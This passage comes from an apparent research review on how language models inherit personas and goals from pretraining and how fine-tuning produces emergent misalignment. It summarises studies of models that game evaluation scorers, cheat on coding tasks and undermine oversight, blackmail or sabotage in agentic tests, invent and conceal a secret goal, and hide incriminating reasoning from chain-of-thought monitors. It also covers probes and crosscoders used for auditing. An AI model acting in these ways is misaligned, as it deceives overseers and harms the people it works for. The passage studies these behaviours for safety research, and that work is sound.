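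Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning. In the earlier experiments, another model had been told to write the bad examples, so fine-tuning could have copied traces of the character that model had adopted. A reward is only a number and carries no such traces, but the reasoning model o3-mini still became broadly misaligned when the team rewarded it for wrong answers. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a different persona, such as a "bad boy". They suggest that training drew on a representation the model already had.

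GPT-4o had been through post-training before the harmful fine-tuning, however, so only copies saved during pretraining could show when these features appeared.

### Persona vectors in early pretraining

Researchers have used such copies to work out when persona vectors form. Chen and colleagues introduced these vectors in 2025. Researchers find one by averaging a model's activations over text that expresses a trait and subtracting the average over text that expresses its opposite. Marks and colleagues report that the vector for "evil" can be broken down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, each of which responds to pretraining text of that kind. If the network really combines those features, this is close to literal assembly.

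*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 of the released copies of OLMo-3-7B, which were saved throughout pretraining. A base model doesn't reliably follow an instruction to play a part, so the researchers described a character called Alex who intended to cause harm, and had the model continue the text. They then did the same with a harmless Alex and compared the activations. They repeated the procedure for sycophancy, rudeness and humour.

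Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, because the method works only once a model can write coherent text. The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Vectors from the early checkpoints could still steer the fully post-trained model.

The directions kept changing after they first appeared. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. That is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but only about 9 percent of an early vector's squared length lay along the final direction. In a second model, Apertus-8B, evil vectors from most of pretraining had almost no effect on the post-trained version. The OLMo results are good evidence that post-training inherits directions for these traits, but they don't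 show that a post-trained model depends on the inherited direction when it behaves badly, because the researchers added vectors and never removed them.

### Where the Assistant comes from

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the Assistant itself. They prompted three models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, to answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, and averaged the activations for each role. The roles differed most along a direction that ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators and consultants. The default Assistant was near the consultant end. They defined the Assistant axis as the average activation for the default Assistant minus the average for the other roles.

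They then steered two base models with axes from the post-trained versions and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The completions shifted towards supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and away from religious purposes. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant inherits mainly from helpful human characters and picks up other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training. They also found nearly the same main directions in the Gemma base model as in its post-trained version. This is weaker evidence, because they gave the base model text that the post-trained one had written, and two closely related models tend to process the same text similarly.

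The Assistant's traits are less stable than a goal should be. The models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis in simulated conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it in conversations with distressed users or about the model's own nature. The further a role had moved the Qwen model from the Assistant, the more often the model then complied with a harmful request, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the axis measures only how far a model is from its default, not which traits have replaced the Assistant's. Angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon roles gave more harmful answers.

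### Removing and injecting a persona

In July 2026 Nadaf, an independent researcher, tested removal as well as addition in the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using directions found before any harmful fine-tuning.

The model wrote an answer under a neutral prompt. It then read that answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations should reflect how the prompt described the speaker. Nadaf collected these differences separately for code, medicine, finance and extreme sports, and kept the four main directions in each domain. Each domain's four directions define a four-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space.

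To compare two of these subspaces, let the columns of U and V be their directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the rest. Their overlap is

‖UᵀV‖² / 4,

where the double bars with the square mean the sum of the squares of all the entries. Identical subspaces score 1, and random ones score about 4/5,120, or 0.0008. The four domains had an average overlap of 0.513, which is 657 times the random figure. Differences in writing style overlapped even more across domains, at 0.801. But the shared persona subspace overlapped the shared style subspace by only 0.182, so it was not mainly a matter of style.

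Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrow bad data while removing the shared persona subspace from its activations at every step, replacing h with h − UUᵀh. Ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 27.7 percent of the time. With the subspace removed, the rate was 0.0 percent on all 83 groups of test questions. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5 percent. The persona subspace partly overlapped the Assistant axis, but the rate was still zero when Nadaf removed only the part outside that axis.

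For the reverse test, Nadaf injected the subspace into the original model, which had no harmful fine-tuning. As the dose increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 percent, while at least 98 percent of answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length had no such effect. Stronger doses made the text incoherent.

Removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned reduced misalignment by only 36 percent. Once the disposition has formed, it may affect behavior in other ways, or removal may work less well at that stage.

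### Why editing the weights failed

Nadaf could not prevent or undo the misalignment by working on the weights. When a restriction stopped weight updates from pointing along the subspace, the rate was 26.6 percent, compared with 26.7 without the restriction. Three edits after fine-tuning also failed:

- An attempt to remove the harmful disposition, while keeping the ability to portray a bad character, damaged the portrayal more than the disposition.
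- Subtracting the persona component from the fine-tuned weights made no useful difference, since this component was only 0.3 percent of the total change.
- Clearing the subspace from the weights that write to the activations did not raise the dose needed to bring misalignment back. About 97 percent of the relevant structure had re-formed inside the cleared subspace.

One possible reason is that fine-tuning can affect the subspace indirectly. Suppose a layer adds Wx to the activations and u is a direction in the subspace. The layer's contribution along u is uᵀWx. Even if uᵀW is fixed, this contribution changes when earlier layers alter x. Fine-tuning could therefore leave these weights alone and change their input, much as the *Pseudomonas* mutations left the flagellar genes alone and changed their regulator. All three edits used the same method to translate the subspace into weights, so a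 different method might still work.

### How far the subspace result goes

The most serious problem with the removal test is that the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. Its score for following the bad training examples fell from 0.902 to zero. Removal may have left the model unable to represent any bad character, which would also prevent misalignment, but for a less interesting reason. Nadaf did not run the test that would distinguish the two explanations.

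The experiments also began with a model that had already been through post-training, so they can't show whether pretraining built the subspace. They cover one model of one size. Nadaf's version of the original experiment also did not reproduce its control result. Insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time. The educational version of the code, which was expected to lead to fewer, if anything led to more, at 4.5 to 8.0 percent.

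The two datasets' effects differed only on a finer measure. Nadaf calculated how the first training step would change the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. Insecure code shifted the probability further towards misaligned answers than educational code did in 69 percent of the groups of prompts, but the difference was only about 7 percent of the shift common to both.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) also worked with Qwen2.5 models and detected a misaligned persona direction in a base model's activations, before fine-tuning. But they found that fine-tuning doesn't always use this direction. When they trained a 32-billion-weight model on insecure code through low-rank adapters, 3.4 percent of its answers were misaligned and its activations moved towards the persona. When they trained all the weights on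 the same data, 0.3 percent of answers were misaligned and the activations moved slightly away from the persona.

The rate of misaligned answers also varied with adapter size, from 10.4 percent with the smallest adapter to 1.3 percent with the largest. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity for a dedicated insecure-code mechanism, so training reuses the persona as a shortcut, while a larger adapter lets the model learn the narrow task without it. The pattern did not appear in smaller models, and training on bad medical advice caused misalignment about 22 percent of the time even when all the weights could change. Whether fine-tuning reuses an existing persona therefore depends on the data, the model and the training method.

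### Breadth as a by-product

A rival account explains emergent misalignment without any inference about character. On this account, training changes whichever directions help with the narrow task, some of those directions also affect other behaviour, and these side effects add up to broad misalignment. On both accounts, the breadth is a by-product in Gould and Vrba's terms, since nothing in the training data rewarded malice outside the narrow task. The accounts differ on what connects the narrow behaviour to the broad one, which could be a representation of the author or a collection of unrelated side effects.

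The educational control favours the explanation based on the code's author, because under the rival account nearly the same code should have nearly the same side effects. Nadaf's removal and injection tests also support the author explanation, with the reservations already given. But some of Nadaf's measurements fit the rival account better. The first training step on ordinary, harmless conversations pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code did, so most of the early movement had nothing to do with bad intent.

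Nadaf also spread a fixed amount of bad data over four domains. If training examples are evidence about an author, bad behaviour in several domains should be more convincing than the same amount in one. Misaligned answers were more probable after this training than after merging four separately trained adapters. But the probability of aligned answers increased more, so the difference between the two shifted in favour of aligned answers. This experiment does little to decide between the accounts.

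### Goals that belong to no persona

A model could also have a goal that none of its personas has. Marks and colleagues describe a "router", a simple mechanism that post-training might develop to choose which persona to enact. If a developer rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, the router could learn to switch to whichever persona holds a particular user's attention. The system as a whole would then have a stable tendency to increase engagement, even if no persona cared about engagement.

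In their other example, which involves deception, a model can enact Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to enact a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth, so someone looking for a dishonest character inside the model would find none, even though the system would be concealing what it knows.

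Such a router still works with personas from pretraining, and Marks and colleagues expect its goal to follow closely from what training rewarded. A more radical view holds that the underlying model has goals of its own and that the Assistant is a mask. Supporters of this view call the underlying model a "shoggoth", after a fictional monster. Unlike AlphaZero, which pursued a goal without any personas to draw on, a language model already has personas it can reuse.

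Evidence from outside the Assistant's own replies is mixed. When Marks and colleagues left out the usual chat formatting and asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file, as a base model might. A hidden agent with its own aims would have no obvious reason to do this. In another test, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it would get a harmless task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails, but the message stopped before the result. The model completed the message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The base model showed no such preference over 50 versions of the test.

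The coin result shows that the post-trained model's preferences affect text the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. These preferences could belong to the underlying model, or the Assistant's traits could have leaked into the other characters the model enacts. Marks and colleagues do not think the evidence settles which explanation is right.

### Agents that investigate a scorer

A finding from August 2026 is hard to assign to any of these accounts. METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied a group of OpenAI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. It reported that the agents' main goal seemed to be to understand how an evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

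The concepts behind this aim already appear in human writing, which is full of examiners, marking schemes and students trying to work out what the examiner wants. A model could therefore have picked up the aim along with the character of such a student. Reinforcement learning could instead have produced the aim without any particular character, because finding out what a scorer accepts would earn rewards on many tasks. Or the agents may have reasoned that they had to pass and therefore needed to know how the scoring worked. The aim would then be a means to an end, and they might drop it once it stopped helping.

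In an earlier result from Wang and colleagues, models that had learned to cheat on coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight. They scored zero on the main test of misalignment, but their toxic persona feature was more active than before. This suggests that learning to exploit a scorer can involve an existing character feature, but it isn't known whether that feature causes the cheating or only accompanies it.

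Researchers could test the agents by offering them information about a scorer when it could no longer affect their result. If the agents still sought it out, understanding the scorer would be a goal in its own right. Researchers could then find the features active during the search, look for them in the saved base model, and remove them from the agents. If the agents stopped searching but kept their other abilities, that would be good evidence that post-training had assembled the goal from pretrained parts. If they kept searching after researchers removed every persona feature they could find, a router or some other source of agency would become more likely.

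## What assembled goals inherit from their human sources

A part that takes on a new use often keeps legacy constraints, which are limits and connections that suited its old use. If post-training assembles a model's goals from concepts in human writing, those goals may have legacy constraints too.

### A nerve and a false thumb

The left recurrent laryngeal nerve carries signals from the brain to the voice box. It runs down the neck past the voice box, loops under the aorta in the chest and climbs back up, a detour of several metres in a giraffe. In fish, the corresponding nerve takes a direct route to the gills, behind one of the arteries that serve them. As the necks of land animals lengthened and their hearts moved down into the chest, the artery drew the nerve down with it.

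The voice box doesn't need the loop in its nerve. In a small number of people, the artery that usually holds the right-hand nerve down develops differently, and the nerve runs almost straight to the voice box. But the nerve and the artery grow past each other early in the embryo, and apparently no series of small, harmless mutations has removed the loop in any mammal species.

The giant panda grips bamboo with what looks like a thumb but is an enlarged wrist bone. Its real thumb lies alongside the other digits, as in other bears. Xiaoming Wang and colleagues argued in 2022 that the false thumb has not grown longer in at least six million years because pandas also walk on it. The matching bone in the hind foot is also enlarged but has no apparent use. Gould, who made the false thumb famous in an essay, suggested that the two bones became enlarged together because hands and feet share much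 of their development.

A goal built from human concepts might fit a model's situation badly, as the nerve's route fits a giraffe badly, or it might bring along something nobody trained for, like the bone in the panda's foot.

### Paperclips and ancestors

When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the unfinished sentence about a secret goal, the model completed it with "paperclips". It continued with a plan to keep the conversation on the user's needs, reasoned that nobody could detect the goal unless it came up, and then gave an ordinary, friendly answer. The opening sentence supplied the secrecy, but the rest suggests that when a model has to invent a secret goal for an AI, it draws on stories about AI for both the goal and the scheming.

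Other leftovers concern having a body. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". This is weak evidence that the model was portraying a human, because popular science writers usually say "we" and the model may have copied them. Claims a model makes about itself are harder to explain that way. OpenAI's o3 has claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded either claim, but a human programmer or shopkeeper might well say such things.

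### Traits that arrive together

Suppose one in ten of the characters a model can enact is sarcastic, and 40 percent of the sarcastic characters give bad advice, compared with 5 percent of the others. Overall, 8.5 percent of the characters give bad advice. If fine-tuning rewards sarcasm until the model enacts only sarcastic characters, that rate rises to 40 percent, even if no training example contained bad advice.

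Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer as if it were living in the 19th century. For example, it stated that the United States had 38 states. The bird names and the number of states are related only because both appear in the writing of the same generation.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that a model can also pick up related preferences together. The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on stories in which one person helped another with a spreadsheet or a personal crisis. The helper always gave good advice, but body language suggested which kind of task the helper enjoyed. After stories about helpers who liked spreadsheets, the model chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional one 66 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent after neutral stories and 16 percent after stories with the opposite preference. It also chose logic puzzles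 over finding comforting books and films 61 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent after neutral stories, although neither kind of task appeared in the training stories.

The assistant picked up more from characters who resembled it. In another set of stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. (Half the models had the animals swapped.) Afterwards the assistant showed the helpful characters' quirk in about 50 percent of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10 percent.

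These quirks are hard to explain with the persona selection model. Probably no character in pretraining had this habit, so fine-tuning attached a new trait to a familiar kind of character instead of just selecting an existing persona. The traits a model inherits with a character therefore come partly from human writing and partly from later training.

### From features back to documents

Vetter and colleagues tried to trace bad traits to the kind of text they came from. They fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and fine-tuned copies of the same models on good advice. They then compared the activity of sparse autoencoder features in the two sets of models. The harmful training amplified features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions. It suppressed features for refusal, crisis response, empathetic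 language and the assistant's identity. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with good or bad behaviour.

The researchers steered the models with 126 promising features, and 25 of these caused misaligned answers. For 23 of the 25, they then searched a million web pages for the text that activated each feature most. Some features were most active on passages with fictional villains, and others on accounts of domination and control, including first-person accounts of abuse. The sarcasm features were most active on mockery and irony on many subjects. Many of the pages were blogs, opinion pieces and fan sites about fictional characters.

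Training on these pages did not reliably make the models misaligned. The researchers cleaned up 1,000 pages for each of three features, keeping their content and tone, and paired each page with a matching user request. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 percent, in a model that also produced incoherent text 32 percent of the time. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same pages. After training on these pairs, one Gemma model reached 10.4 percent while staying mostly coherent, and another reached 10.8 percent using pairs based on the first model's feature. Pairs based on random pages produced less misalignment (4.0 percent in the first Gemma model), so the content of the pages also mattered.

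Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role. A harmful answer to a user's question is much more direct evidence of what the assistant is like than a web page about a villain. The results from *Story Imprinting* fit this if resemblance to an assistant is what matters, since its helpful characters were much more like an assistant than its villains were. But the request-and-response format can't be the whole explanation, because the cleaned-up pages also came with user requests. Text written by a language model may also be easier for another model to learn from.

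The developers of the four models have not released their training data, so the researchers searched a public collection of web pages instead. They found the kind of writing that activates these features, but it may not be the writing that created them.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

To find out whether pretraining text causes a trait, researchers have to change the text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most of the material about AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. These documents made up about 1 percent of the total. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

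The researchers then asked each base model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of scenarios, with one good and one bad option. Some scenarios matched the synthetic documents and others did not. The models chose the bad option at these rates:

| Text about AI in pretraining | Matching scenarios | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
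| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The 51 percent figure is close to chance, since a model guessing between two options would choose the bad one half the time. The added documents may therefore only have removed a slight preference for the good option, and they made no difference to the other scenarios. The good examples had a much clearer effect, since both rates are far below chance. Removing text about AI also helped, which suggests that what people ordinarily write about AI makes models somewhat worse.

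All four models then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the bad option 9 percent of the time in the matching scenarios, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that more examples of bad behaviour early in training may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. That would make sense if training can weaken an existing feature more easily than it can suppress behaviour with no clear feature behind it. But they trained only one model of each kind, so the result could be due to chance.

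### Changing what an example implies

Developers can also keep the training answers and change the prompt. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove it afterwards. The instruction changes what the answers imply about the assistant. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

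*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested the method by finetuning GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the finetuned model later answered in English, often still in capitals. When "You are a malicious, evil assistant" was added to training on insecure code, the model still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. A similar-looking prompt that did not mention the code's flaws had no such effect.

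They propose that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training has less to change. The model gives each possible answer a score, then converts the scores to probabilities. If p is the probability of the training answer, the loss is −ln p, and its slope with respect to that answer's score is p − 1. When the probability is 0.01, training therefore pushes the score up with a strength of 0.99. If the prompt raises the probability to 0.9, the strength falls to 0.1.

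This explanation accounts for the Spanish example well and does not require the model to infer anything about a character. In another test, the researchers taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them. This result fits both explanations, because both require the prompt to make the trait more likely.

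The protection is incomplete. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculated models could still become misaligned when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if it was harmless or meant the opposite. Training on insecure code written for educational purposes had seemed to prevent broad misalignment, but they found that GPT-4.1 did become misaligned after that training if the test questions mentioned an educational purpose. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings the suppressed behaviour back more strongly when it produces activations closer to those from the inoculation prompt. Inoculation seems to tie the trait to a context rather than prevent the model from learning it.

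### Familiar values and familiar vices

Inheritance can help because human characters come with more good traits than developers could train one by one. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which it gave users thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas. They tested the model in situations where it could itself blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The average rate of such behaviour fell from 22 percent to about 1 percent. The training may have carried over because, in human writing, people who give wise advice about dilemmas usually also behave decently when they face one.

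Models also inherit vices from the same source. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 models blackmailed people in tests because their safety training was mostly ordinary chat, so when they had to act on their own, they fell back on expectations from pretraining, probably including science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes more recent models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud. People commit these offences too, but that doesn't show that the models learned them from human examples, since a reward for finishing a task could encourage the same acts.

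Some human traits may not suit an AI. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Panic can help a person escape danger quickly, but it has no obvious use to a program choosing its next move. Human ideas about survival may fit even less well, because a model can run as many copies, lose its memory between conversations, and be switched off and on again. Marks and colleagues point out that fiction has few characters who are comfortable with these conditions, and recommend writing some for the training data.

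### Whether training wears the inheritance away

Post-training has not removed these inherited tendencies in the experiments so far. The differences that Tice and colleagues created in pretraining persisted through supervised fine-tuning and training on preferred answers, though they did not test reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on positive stories about AI and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. Their best version reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and they report that such gains lasted through reinforcement learning. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns, however, that further training can erode good behaviour, and proposes building the assistant's character into pretraining from the start.

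More training can also hide a trait without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The models could pass the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers when prompts shared features with the code, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string. When the researchers instead mixed the two kinds of data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time on the standard tests, even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the mix. The rate was 25 percent when the prompts asked for the Python format.

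The laryngeal nerve has kept its loop because there seems to be no easy way to lose it. An inherited trait in a model may last simply because nothing in training opposes it. Claude's safety training rarely covered using tools on its own, and ordinary chat examples seldom require Python strings. If this explanation is right, the length of post-training matters less than how many kinds of situation it covers. Researchers could test this by giving two copies of a model the same amount of safety training, one on chat alone and the other on a wide range of tasks, and comparing them in situations neither had seen.

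## Whether assembled goals are easier to read and quicker to change

If post-training builds a model's goals from concepts in human writing, researchers may find those goals easier to recognise inside the network because they already know the concepts. A little training may also be enough to redirect a goal, much as one mutation redirected NtrC towards the flagellar genes. The two claims need separate evidence, since a goal could be easy to read but hard to change, or the reverse.

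### Reasons to expect readable goals

Marks and colleagues give three reasons why it should be feasible to check a model's goals by examining its activations. If the model's behaviour comes from personas, dangerous behaviour should come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, which narrows the search. The network should also represent the Assistant's deception much as it represents deception by people in pretraining text, so researchers can use that text to find the representation. Finally, a model that selects one persona from many may keep that persona's traits active while it runs, which researchers could detect.

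Researchers usually do this with a probe. They collect activations from passages that show a trait and passages that don't, then find a direction w and a constant b such that w·h + b is positive for activations h from the first group and negative for those from the second. Anthropic uses probes for traits such as deception when it audits models before release.

A probe trained on ordinary text works on a fine-tuned model only if the trait's direction has stayed roughly the same. Suppose the probe's direction w has length 1, and the fine-tuned model represents the trait with strength s along a direction whose cosine similarity to w is c. The trait then adds cs to the probe's reading. The probe loses 10 percent of the signal if c is 0.9, but 70 percent if c is 0.3, which is the similarity between the earliest and final persona vectors in OLMo. Ordinary variation between texts may hide the remaining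 30 percent.

Some evidence suggests that the relevant traits are active and can be found. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the rise in the toxic persona feature's activity separated every misaligned version of GPT-4o from every aligned one. They also repeated the first stage of their search without the misalignment questions, ranking features only by how much their activity rose on the fine-tuning examples. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked among the top 100 of 2.1 million. Researchers could run this stage without knowing what had gone wrong, but they would need to know that to work out which of the 100 features caused harm.

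### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A harder test is to work out what a model learned in fine-tuning without seeing the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave an AI agent this test on 33 models. Twenty had learned invented facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six had learned to keep a word secret in a game, and one had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning.

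The researchers ran each model and its original on the first five tokens of 10,000 web passages that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each position, they averaged the difference between the activations in the middle layer:

δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original).

To translate δ into words, they inserted it into a prompt that normally makes a model repeat a word. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding δ to its activations. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model that had been trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks.

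With these results and five exchanges with the models, the agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the models. Without them, it did so for 39 percent, even with 50 exchanges.

Much of what the agent could read was the topic of the training data. For the financial model, the most likely words included "stocks" and "investments", which reveal a topic but not the model's goal. The scoring was also lenient. For the models trained on harmful advice, the agent passed if it named the topic or noticed that the advice was bad. The top two grades required much more detail, and the agent reached one of them for only 30 percent of all the models.

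The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a constant shift towards baking lowers the loss on all of them. Minder and colleagues tested this in three models by replacing the activations along δ with those of the original model. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three, while the loss on ordinary text fell in two.

Adding ordinary pretraining text to the fine-tuning data removed most of the traces. One part ordinary text to ten parts fine-tuning data weakened them considerably, and with equal parts the agents could no longer reliably identify even the topic. One small Llama model also learned the invented facts less well with the added text. Broad training of the kind that produces a chat model left few traces or none, so the 91 percent figure is weak evidence of how readable a commercial assistant's goals would be. But the method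 detects only a constant shift on unrelated text, so it could miss a goal that becomes active only in relevant situations, even if the goal is readable in those situations.

### Finding small changes with a crosscoder

Crosscoders can in principle find changes of this more selective kind, but their bias towards shared features is a particular problem in narrow fine-tuning, where the changes are small and rare. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserved 80 percent of the features for differences and added a term to the loss,

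‖Δ − (W_fine-tuned − W_original)z‖².

Here Δ is the difference between the two models' activations, z lists the strengths of the reserved features, and the two matrices hold those features' directions in each model. Shared features can't reduce this term, so training has to use the reserved ones to represent whatever fine-tuning changed.

They tried the method on ten models with 1 to 9 billion weights, fine-tuned in the same four ways as the 33 above, and examined the three features in each that leaned most towards the fine-tuned model. In all ten models, steering with at least one of these features affected the fine-tuned behaviour, whereas the best earlier crosscoder succeeded on six. To check for false discoveries, they compared a model with an identical copy, and no feature leaned noticeably towards either. This check is easy to pass, because identical models give identical activations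 on the same text. Comparing a model with a version fine-tuned on harmless data would be a harder test, because the two would have real differences that don't matter.

The features found in the models trained on harmful advice seem to represent more than topics. Adding the main feature to the original model, which had no harmful fine-tuning, also made it misaligned. In models trained on bad medical advice, steering often produced risky financial suggestions instead of medical ones, which is what we would expect if the feature represented a general tendency to give harmful advice. A second feature controlled whether the model refused requests.

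Adding the main feature to the original models increased misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment by a smaller amount. Kassem and colleagues suggest that the feature mainly amplifies harmful answers, and that subtracting it does not suppress them as strongly. Fine-tuning may also have changed other features that the crosscoder missed.

### Visible features and unfamiliar roles

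Reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is. Marks and colleagues call this bias a streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there. Suppose fine-tuning changes 50 old features and creates 50 new ones, and researchers can interpret 80 percent of the old and 20 percent of the new. They will interpret 40 old features and 10 new ones, so reuse will seem four times as common as novelty even though the two are equally common.

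Translating δ into words probably has this bias, because it works only if the rest of the network already turns that direction into a word. Biologists can have a similar bias. The CRISPR experiments on butterfly eyespots tested *Distal-less* and *spalt*, two genes already known from other structures, so they could not have found a gene that was new to eyespots.

Examining more features won't remove the bias if the new ones are also hard to interpret. Researchers can learn more by removing all the features they have found and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. By that measure, current methods leave a lot unexplained. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from a model that was already misaligned, almost two thirds of the misalignment remained.

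A feature can also play a different role after fine-tuning than it did in the original model. In a model that had acquired a liking for cats through fine-tuning, Kassem and colleagues found a feature that responded to words about cats and to number patterns like those in the training data. When they subtracted the feature from the fine-tuned model and asked for its favourite animal, the model answered that it had none. When they added the feature to the original model, its output expressed affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats. Someone who labelled the feature from its effect on the original model might call it "fondness for animals" and miss the specific preference that fine-tuning had produced.

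The same mistake could be more serious with deception. A deception feature might be active because the model is lying, has noticed someone else's lie, or is writing a crime story. A router that chose between personas for its own purpose would be even harder to detect, because researchers might be able to read every persona's traits without being able to read the router's reason for choosing among them.

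Activations can also help predict behaviour without revealing a goal. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning and used them to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation between questions, so the model's earlier structure seems to influence where misalignment appears. But the predictions used randomly chosen directions that weren't tied to any concept, so we can't infer the model's goal from them.

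Other ways of reading a model may become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. However, the evidence that Astra could evade monitoring comes largely from tests that instructed it to try.

### Realignment with a few examples

According to the argument for abrupt change, a goal is a pointer to an existing concept. If a network already has concepts of both a careful adviser and a malicious one, training only has to change which concept controls its answers.

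Wang and colleagues found that further training can quickly reverse misalignment. They took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned, all because of a single ambiguous case. They give different counts of the examples needed, from 120 to 200, which is at most about 3 percent of the number used to misalign the model.

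Retraining on correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 percent of answers misaligned. It suppressed the broad misalignment but left the model more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. This fits the idea of a pointer to a persona. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

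Later work casts doubt on how general such rapid recovery is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples were enough to realign the model, which then stayed aligned despite the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again.

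It isn't clear why length mattered so much, and the experiment used one model and mainly one subject. But the experiment shows that a property unrelated to values can make a goal seem to change quickly and permanently. The GPT-4o result needs the same check.

### Sudden behaviour and sudden features

A model's behaviour can change suddenly even if the feature behind it changes gradually. Suppose a model enacts a malicious persona with probability

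p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ),

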